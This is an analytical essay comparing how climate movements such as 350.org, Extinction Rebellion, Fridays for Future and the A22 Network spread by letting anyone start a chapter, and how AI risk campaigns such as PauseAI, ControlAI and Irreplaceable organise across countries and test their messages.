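Most of the groups that lobbied or marched at Copenhagen had staff and members before they joined a coalition. Around the same time, other climate campaigners began trying to reach people who belonged to no group. They published a name, a message and instructions, and invited strangers to set up chapters without asking permission. 350.org, Extinction Rebellion, Fridays for Future and the A22 Network all grew by some version of this method.

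### How a movement spreads by copying

American organisers call the fullest version of this approach "momentum-driven organising". The founders settle the movement's demands and rules before the launch and teach them to newcomers in short training sessions. Some newcomers then train others. A chapter does not have to send its plans to a head office, because its members have already learned the demands and rules.

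The attraction of letting anyone start a chapter is speed. In a hypothetical case, a centre that vets and adds ten new chapters a month would add 120 in a year. If ten chapters instead each inspired another every two months, and the new ones did the same, there would be 640 after a year. Some real movements have spread very fast. Rowell (2009) reported in *Get Ready to Join 350* that 350.org claimed nearly 200,000 activists across 170 countries eighteen months after the writer Bill McKibben and a few students had started promoting the idea.

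The four movements differed in what they asked newcomers to copy.

| Movement | What newcomers copied | What they decided themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 350.org | One number and a day of action | The kind of event, allies, national policy |
| Extinction Rebellion | Three demands and ten principles | Targets, timing, form of nonviolent protest |
| Fridays for Future | A name and the school strike | National demands, allies, spokespeople |
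| A22 Network | Disruptive tactics and a type of demand | The demand itself, usually the name |

### 350.org and its affiliates

350.org is named after 350 parts per million, the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere that the climate scientist James Hansen considered safe. The level was already 389 when O'Neil (2009) interviewed Phil Aroneanu of 350.org for *Setting the Bar at 350*. Aroneanu said people needed only to gather somewhere on 24 October and photograph themselves with the number. 350.org later counted 5,245 actions in 181 countries, from bike rides to a dive at the Great Barrier Reef.

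Aroneanu also said that 350.org took no position on climate bills in the United States, although Hansen opposed the emissions trading that some politicians favoured. The group mainly wanted an international agreement. Supporters who disagreed about American law could therefore campaign for the same number, but they could not use it to decide which bill to support.

According to 350 Network Council's *Our Story*, local leaders in the United States began campaigning under the 350 name in 2009. Their groups are legally and financially independent of 350.org, and the largest now have annual budgets of more than $1 million. The groups formed the council in 2018 to learn from one another.

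That independence mattered in November 2025, when 350.org ran short of money. *Green group 350.org suspends US operations* (Colman, 2025) reported a 25% fall in the group's income for its 2025 and 2026 financial years. 350.org suspended its programmes in the United States and some other countries but kept three American staff in the hope of restarting. 350 Seattle's *Response to 350.org Suspending U.S. Operations* (2025) regretted the sudden end of decade-long partnerships but said its own priorities were unaffected. In Massachusetts, *Press Release* (Bell, 2025) pointed out that 350 Mass and the other council groups had more than 70 staff between them.

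The affiliates had outgrown the organisation that inspired them, at least in the United States. Its staffing changes still affected them somewhat, since they had to explain to supporters that they were not closing. Disenhouse (2025) did this for the San Diego group in a letter titled *SanDiego350’s work for climate justice continues, despite changes to 350.org’s U.S. staffing*.

350.org itself continues on a smaller scale. In *Closing a chapter, my hope intact*, a departing executive's farewell, Gastal (2025) described deep cuts around the world and a narrower focus, with continued support for local groups. A year later 350.org was campaigning at COP31 in Antalya. It welcomed governments' refusal to accept what it considered a bad deal, according to *No final outcome at COP31* (Quijano, 2026).

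### Extinction Rebellion's demands and principles

Extinction Rebellion (XR) started in Britain in 2018 and gave newcomers much more to learn. It demanded that the government tell the truth about the climate and ecological emergency, follow the decisions of a citizens' assembly, and halt biodiversity loss and cut net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2025, a deadline that has now passed.

Extinction Rebellion UK's *Our Principles and Values* sets out ten principles, here in shortened form:

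1. Share a vision of a world fit for future generations.
2. Mobilise 3.5% of the population, the share XR thinks necessary for "system change".
3. Build a healthy and resilient culture.
4. Challenge both ourselves and a "toxic system".
5. Reflect and learn.
6. Welcome everyone.
7. Break down hierarchies of power.
8. Avoid blaming and shaming individuals.
9. Stay nonviolent.
10. Rely on autonomy and decentralisation.

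Anyone who follows the principles of Extinction Rebellion (XR) may act in its name. The founders copied both the principles and this permission from RisingUp!, the activist network from which XR came. A document by RisingUp! (2018) has nearly the same principles and ends with the same permission.

Most of the principles concern how members treat each other and the public, but the second contains a factual claim. The 3.5% figure comes from research on past campaigns, chiefly attempts to overthrow governments or end foreign occupations, and it is doubtful that it applies to climate policy in a democracy. In Britain, 3.5% would be well over two million people. A claim like that is hard to withdraw once hundreds of groups have taught it to their recruits.

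American activists soon added a fourth demand, for a just transition that would put vulnerable communities and Indigenous sovereignty first and include reparations for environmental injustice. In *What Makes XR Different*, Extinction Rebellion NYC similarly asks that every change give priority to the communities hurt most. Some Americans thought the demand would put off potential supporters and formed a rival group called XR America. Extinction Rebellion Bald Eagles has a different fourth demand, for worldwide net zero emissions and "planetary repair" by 2030.

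XR's rules did little to settle such disputes. The long version, Extinction Rebellion UK's *Principles and Values*, allows people to act in XR's name if they pursue the three goals and follow the ten principles, while the short version mentions only the principles. Neither wording rules out an extra demand, so two groups in the same country could ask for different things and each reasonably consider itself part of XR.

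### The London Underground action

In October 2019, Extinction Rebellion (XR) held two weeks of protests in London. On 15 October, a small group announced that it would disrupt the Underground. Many members were appalled, because the trains were a low-carbon way to travel and most passengers were going to work.

Left Foot Forward's *Extinction Rebellion supporters voted overwhelmingly against tube shutdown going ahead* (2019) reported a poll on the messaging app Telegram in which 73% of 3,754 voters rejected the action in all circumstances. An assembly of about 1,500 people in Trafalgar Square also opposed it. XR's Prison Liaison Team, which supports activists who risk jail, passed the objections on to the planners, some of whom then withdrew.

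The others went ahead on Thursday morning, climbing onto trains at Stratford, Canning Town and Shadwell. At Canning Town, passengers pulled two of them off the roof, and the footage dominated the news. Organisers cancelled a shutdown of Gatwick airport because of the reaction. According to Tarrant (2019), in *Extinction Rebellion*, senior figures called the Underground action a "mistake".

Extinction Rebellion UK's *Today's tube action* (2019), published the same day, acknowledged that very few people in XR had wanted the action, but anybody could do anything in XR's name that did not conflict with its principles. After two other controversial proposals that year, XR had begun to require other teams to scrutinise "national" actions. This check did not apply to the Underground action because the group had not used the national process.

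The plan also didn't clearly break a principle. It involved no violence, although footage from Canning Town showed an activist on the roof kicking at a commuter who was climbing up to reach him. XR had good reason to be strict about violence. In one statement, it calls nonviolence non-negotiable because a breach would endanger the whole international network. But a nonviolent action against a badly chosen target can also damage every other group, and the principles included no rule about who should judge targets. Under a brand licence, somebody could have threatened to take the name away from the planners, but XR had already given it to everyone.

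Having more groups also makes it more likely that at least one will make a bad decision. If 200 groups consider a harmful action and each independently has a 1% chance of misjudging it and going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, compared with about 10% for ten groups. Philosophers call a related problem the unilateralist's curse, in which anyone can act alone, so the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the result. In the Telegram poll, about 1,000 people did not rule out the Underground action, and it took only a handful to stop the trains.

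Some members doubted that the planners were as independent as XR claimed. In Loomio's *What have you learned from the Canning Town action?* (2019), an online discussion, one member alleged that their independence was a pretence that let the organisers ignore most members. Dazed (2019) reported that the planners belonged to an affinity group (a small team that trains and acts together) formed a month after XR's launch. The allegation is unproven, but the rule would make it easy for influential people to disclaim an unpopular action.

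Extinction Rebellion (XR) promised to take better account of members' feedback. At the end of 2022 the British organisation announced that it would stop making public disruption its main tactic, and in April 2023 it held a large, orderly gathering in London with many other groups. Extinction Rebellion Netherlands has the same ten principles, but in September 2023 its activists began blocking a motorway in The Hague every day to demand an end to fossil fuel subsidies. They paused after nearly four weeks, when parliament asked the government for plans to phase out the subsidies. XR still had active groups in 2026, when it took part in a march about AI.

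### Who speaks for Fridays for Future?

Fridays for Future had even fewer shared rules. In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, a 15-year-old Swede, began a school strike for the climate. Students in other countries copied the strike and the name, and chose their own national demands. They also opened social media accounts, some under the name Fridays for Future International, which suggested a head office.

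*Fridays for Future’s Tweets against Israel* (2023), an investigation by the German Jewish newspaper Jüdische Allgemeine, examined who ran Fridays for Future's international Twitter account. It was based on about 1,500 pages of messages from the Telegram group that managed the account. Any Fridays for Future activist could in principle join the group, which had about 50 members, but fewer than a dozen unelected members largely determined what the account published to its almost 150,000 followers. Members voted on proposed tweets, and three or four votes in favour were often enough.

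In January 2023 the account posted a tweet accusing Israel of apartheid and ending "Yallah Intifada!". The German group distanced itself. Three-quarters of the Telegram group then voted to temporarily limit tweets on the Middle East and other controversial subjects to urgent material, but the tweets about the conflict continued. The newspaper traced at least ten tweets over a year to one activist whom the German group had expelled. He denied having a central role and said the accusations behind his expulsion were contrived.

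The dispute became much more serious after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began bombing Gaza. Later that month, a post on the international Instagram account accused Israel of "75 years of oppression and ethnic cleansing" and Western media of failing to report Palestinian deaths. According to The Irish Times' *Pressure builds on German Fridays for Future over Thunberg Gaza claims* (2023), nobody had told the German group about the post beforehand. Different activists ran the Instagram and Twitter accounts, so the earlier investigation does not show who wrote the post.

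The German group replied that the account "does not speak for us", The Local reported. Luisa Neubauer, its best-known member, rejected the post's content and said national groups were autonomous. The Algemeiner's *Climate Change Activist Group Founded by Greta Thunberg Splits Over Pro-Hamas Messages* quoted her as saying the Germans would have nothing to do with the global accounts until no single group could use them for "disinformation and hate".

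Supporters of the international position thought the Germans were abandoning the movement's commitment to justice. The Swedish group wrote in newspaper articles that December, "We have always been political", according to *Thunberg reiterates support for Palestinians after criticism*. The New Arab's *German climate movement falling apart over Palestine* quoted a critic who thought German climate activists were conforming to their country's official view of Israel.

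Both sides of the argument included activists from Germany and from other countries. One of the German group's spokeswomen wrote of "genocide" in Gaza, while a Brazilian activist was the Twitter account's sharpest critic in the account's Telegram group. Neubauer said in Table.Media's *Neubauer* (2023) that activists in Austria, Switzerland and France were close to the German position, though most of the international climate movement was not.

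#### What changed afterwards

The Central Council of Jews in Germany called for a real separation, including a new name. Neubauer refused, and Aussiedlerbote's *Neubauer sticks to the name "Fridays for Future"* quoted her as calling a name change "symbolic politics". Amnesty's board could suspend its Israeli section and take back the name, but neither side in Fridays for Future had such power over the other. The people who ran the international accounts could not expel the German group, and the largest national group could not make them stop posting.

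Working together became harder. Neubauer told Table.Media that the German group had helped many others to protest at the 2022 climate conference in Egypt, but that cooperation now always involved explanation and mediation. A group using the name "Fridays for Future International" still signed Statewatch's *We must build a different future while we can*, a 2025 statement on migration, Palestine and the Mediterranean. Neubauer has since called it a mistake that the German group did not emphasize Palestinian suffering more, according to Particle.news' *Luisa Neubauer Details Panic Attack and Reassesses FFF’s Gaza Response*, a summary of a podcast interview.

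The German group had other problems besides the controversy over Gaza. DW's *Fridays for Future in Germany has a new strategy* (2024) called the controversy perhaps the most serious blow to the movement in Germany, but also reported that voters had become more worried about war, inflation and immigration. The local group in Marburg dissolved because it saw no prospects. The national organisation turned to joint campaigns with the public transport union ver.di.

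A climate movement that lets anyone start a chapter can still organise a national protest. *Auf die Straße am 13.11.!* (Auer, 2026) called people to a strike on 13 November 2026, during COP31, because governments had broken most of their promises. About 3,000 people came in Hamburg, and *Klimastreiks in Hamburg und Bremen* (Böhm, 2026) found that turnout in both cities was lower than in earlier years.

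### The A22 Network

Whereas XR groups shared ambitious demands and chose their own tactics, groups in the A22 Network, named after April 2022, shared tactics and chose a modest demand for each country. A small number of people would block roads or disrupt public events, accept arrest and keep returning until the government gave way. The demand had to be specific enough for a government to grant quickly and reasonable enough that refusing it would look stubborn.

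Just Stop Oil in Britain demanded an end to new oil and gas licences. Dernière Rénovation in France wanted a programme to insulate buildings, and Restore Passenger Rail in New Zealand wanted old train services brought back. The groups shared advice, and some received grants from the Climate Emergency Fund in the United States. Most had different names, which made it harder for the public to blame one group for another's actions. But their tactics still connected them. In October 2022, nine days after Just Stop Oil activists threw soup at a van Gogh in London, Last Generation activists threw mashed potato at a Monet in Potsdam, and journalists covered both protests as part of one wave.

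The same approach had different results in Britain and Germany. In Britain, the Labour Party, then in opposition, promised in 2023 not to issue new oil and gas licences, and it won the election the following year. In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced an end to its protests because its demand had become government policy. By then courts had sentenced several of its members to years in prison.

In Germany, Last Generation began with a demand about food waste, then settled in late 2022 on a motorway speed limit of 100 km/h and a permanent €9 monthly ticket for public transport. In 2023 the government introduced a €49 ticket, which also had other supporters. It did not introduce the speed limit, which the Free Democrats, one of the three governing parties, had kept out of the coalition agreement before the group's roadblocks began. Police raided activists' homes in May 2023 while prosecutors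 investigated whether the group was a criminal organisation, and the group gave up roadblocks in January 2024.

A German speed limit would have been cheap and quick to introduce, but one governing party could block it. In Britain, Just Stop Oil's demand suited Labour, an opposition party that was already moving towards green energy and was likely to win the next election. This suggests that party politics mattered at least as much as the blockades, and perhaps far more, since Labour's leaders repeatedly condemned Just Stop Oil. A national group is probably better placed than an office abroad to judge whether a demand is winnable, though the German group seems to have judged badly.

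Just Stop Oil has stopped its protests, and Last Generation has become Neue Generation ("New Generation"). In October 2026 the renamed group was supporting school protests by another initiative, Gen Z regelt, according to *Ehemalige Klimakleber unterstützen Schülerproteste* (2026).

### Speed and correction

Wong advised centralising the power to propose and enforce an agenda. XR and Fridays for Future centralised neither, yet in 2019 they made climate change much more prominent in several countries within months. The British parliament declared a climate emergency days after XR's April protests, and millions of people joined that September's school strikes. By Wong's measure of success, political salience, letting anyone start a chapter can evidently work very well for a time.

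The policy gains were smaller. Britain adopted a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050, 25 years later than XR had demanded. Parliamentary committees set up a citizens' assembly, but its role was only advisory. XR's rapid growth brought it attention, but governments resisted its demands as they do those of other campaigns.

Open copying also gave these movements some protection if the centre failed, as the 350 groups found. However, they were weak at correcting mistakes. Persuasion made some of the Underground planners withdraw and probably stopped the Gatwick action, but it has to reach every group that might act, whereas a single veto is enough. When persuasion fails, other chapters can only disown what has happened. The German Fridays for Future group had its own audience and a famous spokeswoman to do this, but was still answering for the international account months later.

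Founders who let anyone use the movement's name from the start also find it hard to add controls later. The people most likely to accept a new check are those who already consult others. XR's scrutiny of national actions applied only to its national teams, so it did not cover the group that climbed onto the trains.

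## How are AI risk campaigns organised across countries?

In 2026, PauseAI tried to add central controls to its loose network of volunteers by turning it into a federation with a charter and a brand licence. Other AI risk campaigns have no chapters. ControlAI sends its own staff to lawmakers in several countries, some campaigners ask people only to endorse a statement, and an American coalition has gathered existing organisations behind one slogan. All these arrangements are recent, and most figures about them come from the groups themselves.

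### PauseAI as a volunteer network

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because of the risks from AI. Its first protest took place outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, and only a handful of people came. Volunteers met on the chat platform Discord and in weekly calls. Some then started groups in their own countries by handing out leaflets or writing to politicians.

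In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes recounted PauseAI's history in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for donations. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive, but the account is frank about how fragile the early groups were. Some collapsed when one or two volunteers became busy or moved away.

The network could nevertheless act together. PauseAI called an international protest in October 2023, and by its own account supporters protested in thirteen countries before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. PauseAI had become a registered foundation in February 2024, but it told potential donors that it could not yet afford full-time staff. National groups usually had their own websites and social media accounts, and often their own legal entities. According to PauseAI, their leaders met regularly to coordinate.

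PauseAI received more money in September 2025, from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. At the time, PauseAI counted more than 600 members, had chapters in 13 countries, and was advertising four paid jobs.

Until December 2025, a leadership team of about twenty people shaped PauseAI's direction, with different members attending each meeting. A small paid executive team then replaced it. The new team includes directors for organising and communications, and its leader, Fournes, reports to a board that Meindertsma chairs. Senior volunteers and chapter leaders can advise the executives through a council, though da Rui and Fournes say it gives input but does not vote. PauseAI also adopted the rule that anything not written down does not exist, and moved its decisions from Discord to a shared database.

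### What the Federation Charter controls

PauseAI's Federation Charter, adopted on 26 March 2026, distinguishes informal local groups from chapters, which are formally recognised (PauseAI Global, 2026). A local group may be a few people in one city. It needs approval from the national chapter's leader or PauseAI's organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on PauseAI's website. A chapter must have shown that it can keep a core team together and run sustained campaigns. Chapters receive more support than local groups and bear more responsibility for the movement's reputation.

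Every chapter adopts a common mission statement, core values, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. Chapters may add to these but not contradict them. For example, a chapter could campaign for audits without ever mentioning a pause, but it could not announce that audits make a pause unnecessary.

Da Rui and Fournes see the pause as a way to prevent catastrophe, and would support a better way if one appeared. They keep the pause as their public demand because they think a movement cannot unite behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". Fournes also argues that having one precise demand makes a movement harder for outsiders to take over.

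PauseAI had long expected national groups to follow its strategy while adapting it to their own countries. Its 2026 rules keep that expectation but add detailed duties, according to a copy on a mirror of its website. A chapter must sign a memorandum of understanding and appoint a national lead and a communications lead. Each month it should share notes from a strategy meeting, collect at least 20 signatures, hold a social event and carry out one campaign action. It should also hold a public protest every quarter. Small chapters should recruit at least five people a month, and large ones at least 20.

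PauseAI calls these duties targets and accepts that some chapters will miss them. But if a chapter falls short for three months without explanation, the organising director contacts it, and it may lose its status or get help to rebuild. The targets mostly measure activity, so a chapter could meet nearly all of them while its message drifted. PauseAI therefore needs other controls to keep chapters on message.

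| Control | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Charter and common documents | Adopted |
| Brand licence that the centre can revoke | In force |
| Code of conduct for members | In force |
| Referral of important press requests to the centre | In force |
| Central control of chapters' web domains, social media channels and shared tools | Incomplete |
| Database of contacts and their responses | Being set up |

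PauseAI's local groups pass regional press requests to their national chapter, and important or national requests go to PauseAI's communications director. The 2026 chapter rules also make each chapter's communications lead the main contact for the national press, so someone has to judge which requests are important enough to refer. Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads the German chapter, said that local groups bring high-level requests to him and he takes them to the central organisation.

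PauseAI's incomplete control over its chapters' accounts matters most in a serious dispute. If PauseAI revoked a chapter's licence, the chapter might keep its website and followers, at least until PauseAI took legal action or persuaded the platforms to intervene. The German Fridays for Future group had a related problem with the international accounts. PauseAI also has little financial leverage over its stronger chapters, since it encourages them to raise their own money.

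PauseAI US is a separate entity outside the federation's control, though it is the best-known group using the federation's name in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. It has its own leadership, raises its own donations, lobbies lawmakers and organises volunteers across the United States. The shared name makes the two easy to confuse, which has already caused disputes. PauseAI's website adds to the confusion by listing the American director among its national chapters.

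### The India campaign and the chapters' own work

PauseAI ran its first campaign as a federation a month before it adopted the charter. Ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India, where world leaders were due to meet on 16–20 February 2026, it asked supporters to sign a petition and email their policymakers. Da Rui and Fournes report that twelve chapters took part, and that supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries and collected thousands of signatures.

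They consider the campaign a successful test of the federation's infrastructure. It showed that the centre could get many chapters to make the same request at the same time, which a treaty campaign needs. But PauseAI had organised protests in about as many countries in 2024, without a charter or a professional executive team. Its figures also measure only what supporters did, not how governments responded. PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia, so no chapter in the host country could follow up the campaign.

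Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that chapters had largely planned and delivered the most visible work of early 2026 before the new structure was in place. The centre has since supplied tools that chapters can adapt. For example, Activoice lets a supporter send a personalised email to a politician in under a minute, and each chapter chooses which politicians to target. PauseAI also built a rapid-response system, which it used when Anthropic released Claude Mythos. It has also begun a second joint campaign, about jobs.

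In September 2026 the centre proposed different requests for different governments, all with the same final goal. Public concern had risen sharply after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, Fournes told supporters to contact journalists and politicians over the next few days. He suggested that Americans ask Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, that Britons ask Andy Burnham to host a summit on such a treaty, and that supporters elsewhere ask their governments to act at home and put pressure on Washington.

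PauseAI's most independent chapter is in France. PauseAI reports that the chapter has more than 100 paying members and its own paid staff, and that it started ten local groups in the first half of 2026. The chapter asked candidates in municipal elections to sign pledges on AI safety, which drew national press coverage. It also ran a campaign around the G7 summit on its own initiative, then packaged the materials for other chapters to reuse. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign spread between countries in a similar way.

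The German chapter has concentrated more on politicians and academics. It says it has briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. It also issued its own statement, signed by 152 professors, asking the German government to support "red lines", meaning limits that AI must not cross. This demand differs from a pause, but PauseAI's leaders present the statement as an achievement, so they evidently do not interpret the rule against contradiction very strictly.

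Germany's national chapter also has a routine for starting local groups. A volunteer who works on this full-time plans the first event with a local leader, travels to the city and helps hand out leaflets. The new group then joins a monthly call, and the national chapter tries to make sure the group can continue if its leader leaves.

Chapters sometimes correct each other without involving the executives. An Australian volunteer suggested guidelines that would tell ethical investors how much companies contributed to catastrophic risk. When another Australian raised the idea at a meeting of national chapters, a representative with experience of climate campaigning warned within minutes that companies could use the guidelines for greenwashing. This is one anecdote from a director of the Australian chapter, but it illustrates the benefit that Alonso and colleagues expected from direct communication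 between divisions.

A more basic objection is that most of the federation's chapters are far from the companies it wants to stop. One prospective donor guessed that a treaty was three times as likely to succeed if it started with American policymakers as with Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for this number. Australian volunteers replied that their country has influence as an American ally and a major trading partner of China. They also thought that non-aligned countries such as Indonesia and Singapore could propose terms that neither the United States nor China would see as surrender. If they are right, chapters outside those two countries could be useful, but only once their own governments take up the demand.

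### PauseAI's money after October 2026

Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's total spending since 2023 at under $600,000. They estimated that $300,000 a year would keep the executive team and pay for two training conferences, and that about $1 million a year would also pay for directors of policy, operations and fundraising, more regional organisers and new chapters in Asia. In mid-2026 they warned that the existing money would run out in October.

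Fournes then reported a significant donation that should extend PauseAI's funding by about two months. If that ran out too, PauseAI planned to go back to relying on volunteers. A volunteer from the Australian chapter said the chapter did not depend on the centre's money and would carry on. The British chapter was more at risk because the centre had paid all its costs, about £100,000 a year, and had promised funding only until the end of June.

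PauseAI continued beyond October, at least through its chapters. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported that hundreds joined a march that PauseAI UK organised in London on the weekend of 21–22 November. This is good evidence that the British chapter survived, but outsiders can infer little from it about the executive team, since chapters can operate without one. The extra two months would have lasted until about December, and PauseAI does not appear to have announced what happens after that.

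Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argued on 25 November that grassroots AI campaign groups were badly underfunded and that more money would be useful within weeks. Gates founded one of these groups, Humans in Control, and the organisations themselves supplied most of the descriptions in the article.

### ControlAI and briefings by central staff

The campaign organisation ControlAI relies on paid staff instead of self-governing chapters. Its method is much the same in each parliament. Staff ask a legislator for a meeting, explain the danger of superintelligence and then ask for public support. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. It also works with politicians in the United States and Germany.

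Employing paid staff makes message discipline much simpler. A manager can change a briefing in every country at once, and an employee who dislikes the new version cannot claim to lead an independent national group. But salaries are expensive, and Fournes puts ControlAI's budget at roughly ten times PauseAI's. A visiting expert who gives a legislator a good briefing also may not be a voter in that legislator's district.

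Da Rui and Fournes see ControlAI and PauseAI as complementary. They borrow a scheme from the American strategist Bill Moyer, who thought lasting movements need ordinary citizens who treat a concern as normal, organisers who bring them together, reformers who work inside institutions and rebels who force an issue onto the agenda. They describe ControlAI as a reformer and PauseAI as an organiser. Their main example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support.

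One politician's remark is weak evidence that briefings fail without a movement. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, pointed out that the American government had forced Anthropic to suspend models in June without a visible public campaign for it. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without public pressure, but argued that another administration can quickly reverse such decisions. His argument is stronger for a treaty, which governments must keep for years, than for an emergency order.

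In practice, the roles of PauseAI and ControlAI overlap. PauseAI's main lobbyist in Germany builds relationships with politicians much as ControlAI does, and the two organisations work closely together there. Neither can instruct the other, so German legislators will hear a consistent request only if the two organisations keep agreeing on one.

### Statements and Firebell

A statement can coordinate people who belong to no common organisation, because signatories in any country endorse the same words and otherwise act as they choose. In its statement, PauseAI asks governments for a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

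In September 2025 PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from this statement because some readers thought it implied a short pause. More than 700 people had already signed, and PauseAI invited anyone who disagreed with the change to withdraw. The edit was minor and PauseAI announced it, but signatories who missed the announcement were now supporting a sentence they had never read. A larger change would have required a new round of signatures.

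The more demands a petition makes, the harder it is to tell what each signer wants. In August 2026 WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) asked EU institutions and governments to lead efforts towards a temporary pause. It also asked for stronger data protection, legal responsibility for AI companies and human control over important decisions. Someone who signed because of data protection would also count as a supporter of a pause.

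Organisations that would struggle to work within one federation can still sign the same statement, because they do not have to agree on tactics or on the rest of each other's politics. ControlAI and PauseAI signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which aims to keep humans in charge of AI. So did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America.

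The number of signatures a statement attracts depends heavily on who is asking. The commenter from CeSIA noted that a statement against superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute had won much more support than PauseAI's, and suspected that PauseAI had a weaker reputation. Fournes attributed the difference to PauseAI's smaller reach, since the institute had spent $17 million in 2024. He added that prominent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI to preserve a middle position. He also considers signatures a shallower form of support than organised membership, but as the head of a membership movement he has an interest in that view.

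Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, proposed in November 2026 to build a movement around one statement (Grace 2026, *Memo*). People would join a group called Firebell by agreeing that AI poses a dire threat to humanity and that this is an emergency, though Grace had not yet settled the exact wording. Members would then "make noise" by spreading the message and recruiting others.

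Firebell would give members a private forum and a collection of ideas for action, which they could add to and vote on. Members might raise AI risk at a family dinner, write to a politician, or ring bells across a city at eight every evening. Grace also considered leaderboards showing who had recruited the most people. The plan resembles 350.org's early campaign, in which supporters all used the number 350 but chose their own events.

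Grace expects a simple statement to limit drift and make it easier to police. That seems right for the movement's central claim, because a member either endorses the statement or does not. But the statement describes a problem without proposing a remedy, so one member could tell a politician to ban superintelligence while another asked for more safety research, and both would be faithful to it. That may help Firebell grow in countries with very different politics, but it leaves members without a common request to make of governments. Grace was still asking for feedback in late November, so the proposal has no track record.

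### Freeze AI and other coalitions

A broad coalition can begin with organisations that already have members. The founders of Irreplaceable, an American nonprofit launched in August 2026, include climate activists and leaders from civil rights organisations and trade unions. They want federal legislation on AI, and on 20 October 2026 the group held a national walkout under the slogan "Freeze AI Now".

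Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* named 22 partners, including National Nurses United, Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race, and invited anyone to host a walkout. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses. About two dozen people attended the rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office.

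The coalition set a date and a slogan but let people bring their own reasons. On its website, Irreplaceable quoted AI researchers who feared that AI could kill everyone. In San Francisco, protesters carried placards objecting to the unelected power of technology companies and the water that data centres use. A freeze would address all these complaints for a time, but the participants might disagree about when to end it. Someone worried about water could accept a data centre with a better cooling system, even though better cooling would do nothing about superintelligence.

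Partners also keep their own programmes. Humans in Control wants AI to help people instead of replacing them, and wants companies and governments to take responsibility for harm. Its long-term aim is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. It hopes to make AI safeguards an important issue in the 2028 American election, so its timetable and immediate audience are national, although its final goal is international.

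Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for such breadth because protests about future superintelligence, with carefully hedged demands, can attract only so many people. The turnout in San Francisco is slight evidence against expecting breadth to draw large crowds, since PauseAI had drawn more people in London with a narrower message. However, the comparison is far from conclusive because Irreplaceable was two months old and its supporters had dozens of other places to go.

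PauseAI has also worked in coalitions. In February 2026 it co-organised a march in London with Pull the Plug, a British group concerned about AI's effects on industries, communities and the environment. About 300 people took part in what PauseAI calls the largest AI safety protest up to that time. According to Pull the Plug's *About Us*, the group wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. This demand would conflict with PauseAI's if an assembly decided against a pause.

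Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who had joined the march because of current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at a discussion afterwards. An attendee who supports PauseAI's work disputed this. She said that people sat at tables of about eight, listed their various concerns and did not change their minds, and that the organisers had agreed before the march to demand a pause. She also complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction. Agreeing on a common demand in advance is still an achievement for groups with such different concerns, but it is not evidence that the march changed anyone's mind.

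These marches and walkouts each took place in one country, but the Pro-Human AI Coalition says it has more than 50 organisations on four continents. It plans to align work on state, national and international policy, test which messages move people to act, and cooperate with countries other than the United States and China. Its members keep their own names and leaders, so it will need their agreement on each common position, much as Climate Action Network does.

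## Does the same argument about AI risk work on every public?

Human extinction seems to be a poor opening argument for recruiting the general public, at least in the United States and Britain. It ranked last in two experiments, one in each country. The experiments had different results for which argument works best, and nobody appears to have run the same test on AI messages across many countries. An international movement would need such a test to judge how much freedom its chapters should have to choose their own opening argument.

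### What Americans chose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The team came from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages at random and picked the most and least compelling.

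In its simplest form, the score for a message in this kind of test is:

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

If people saw a message 100 times and chose it as most compelling 35 times and least compelling 15 times, it would score 0.2. Jobs had the highest average score, followed by children. Scores for the three messages about children also varied least, so the exact wording mattered less. Existential risk had the lowest average. The paper's summary describes it as the weakest theme across all demographics, but in the detailed results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

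Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores balance out around zero, and some themes would score below zero even if all six were good at moving people to act. The test shows that Americans found messages about jobs more compelling than messages about extinction, but it doesn't show whether either would lead anyone to act. Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what a campaign could say. One message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality pulled down the average for mental health.

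The same paper draws on the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues sorted respondents into twenty groups by their answers to fifteen questions about AI and society, and recommended two of these groups to campaigners.

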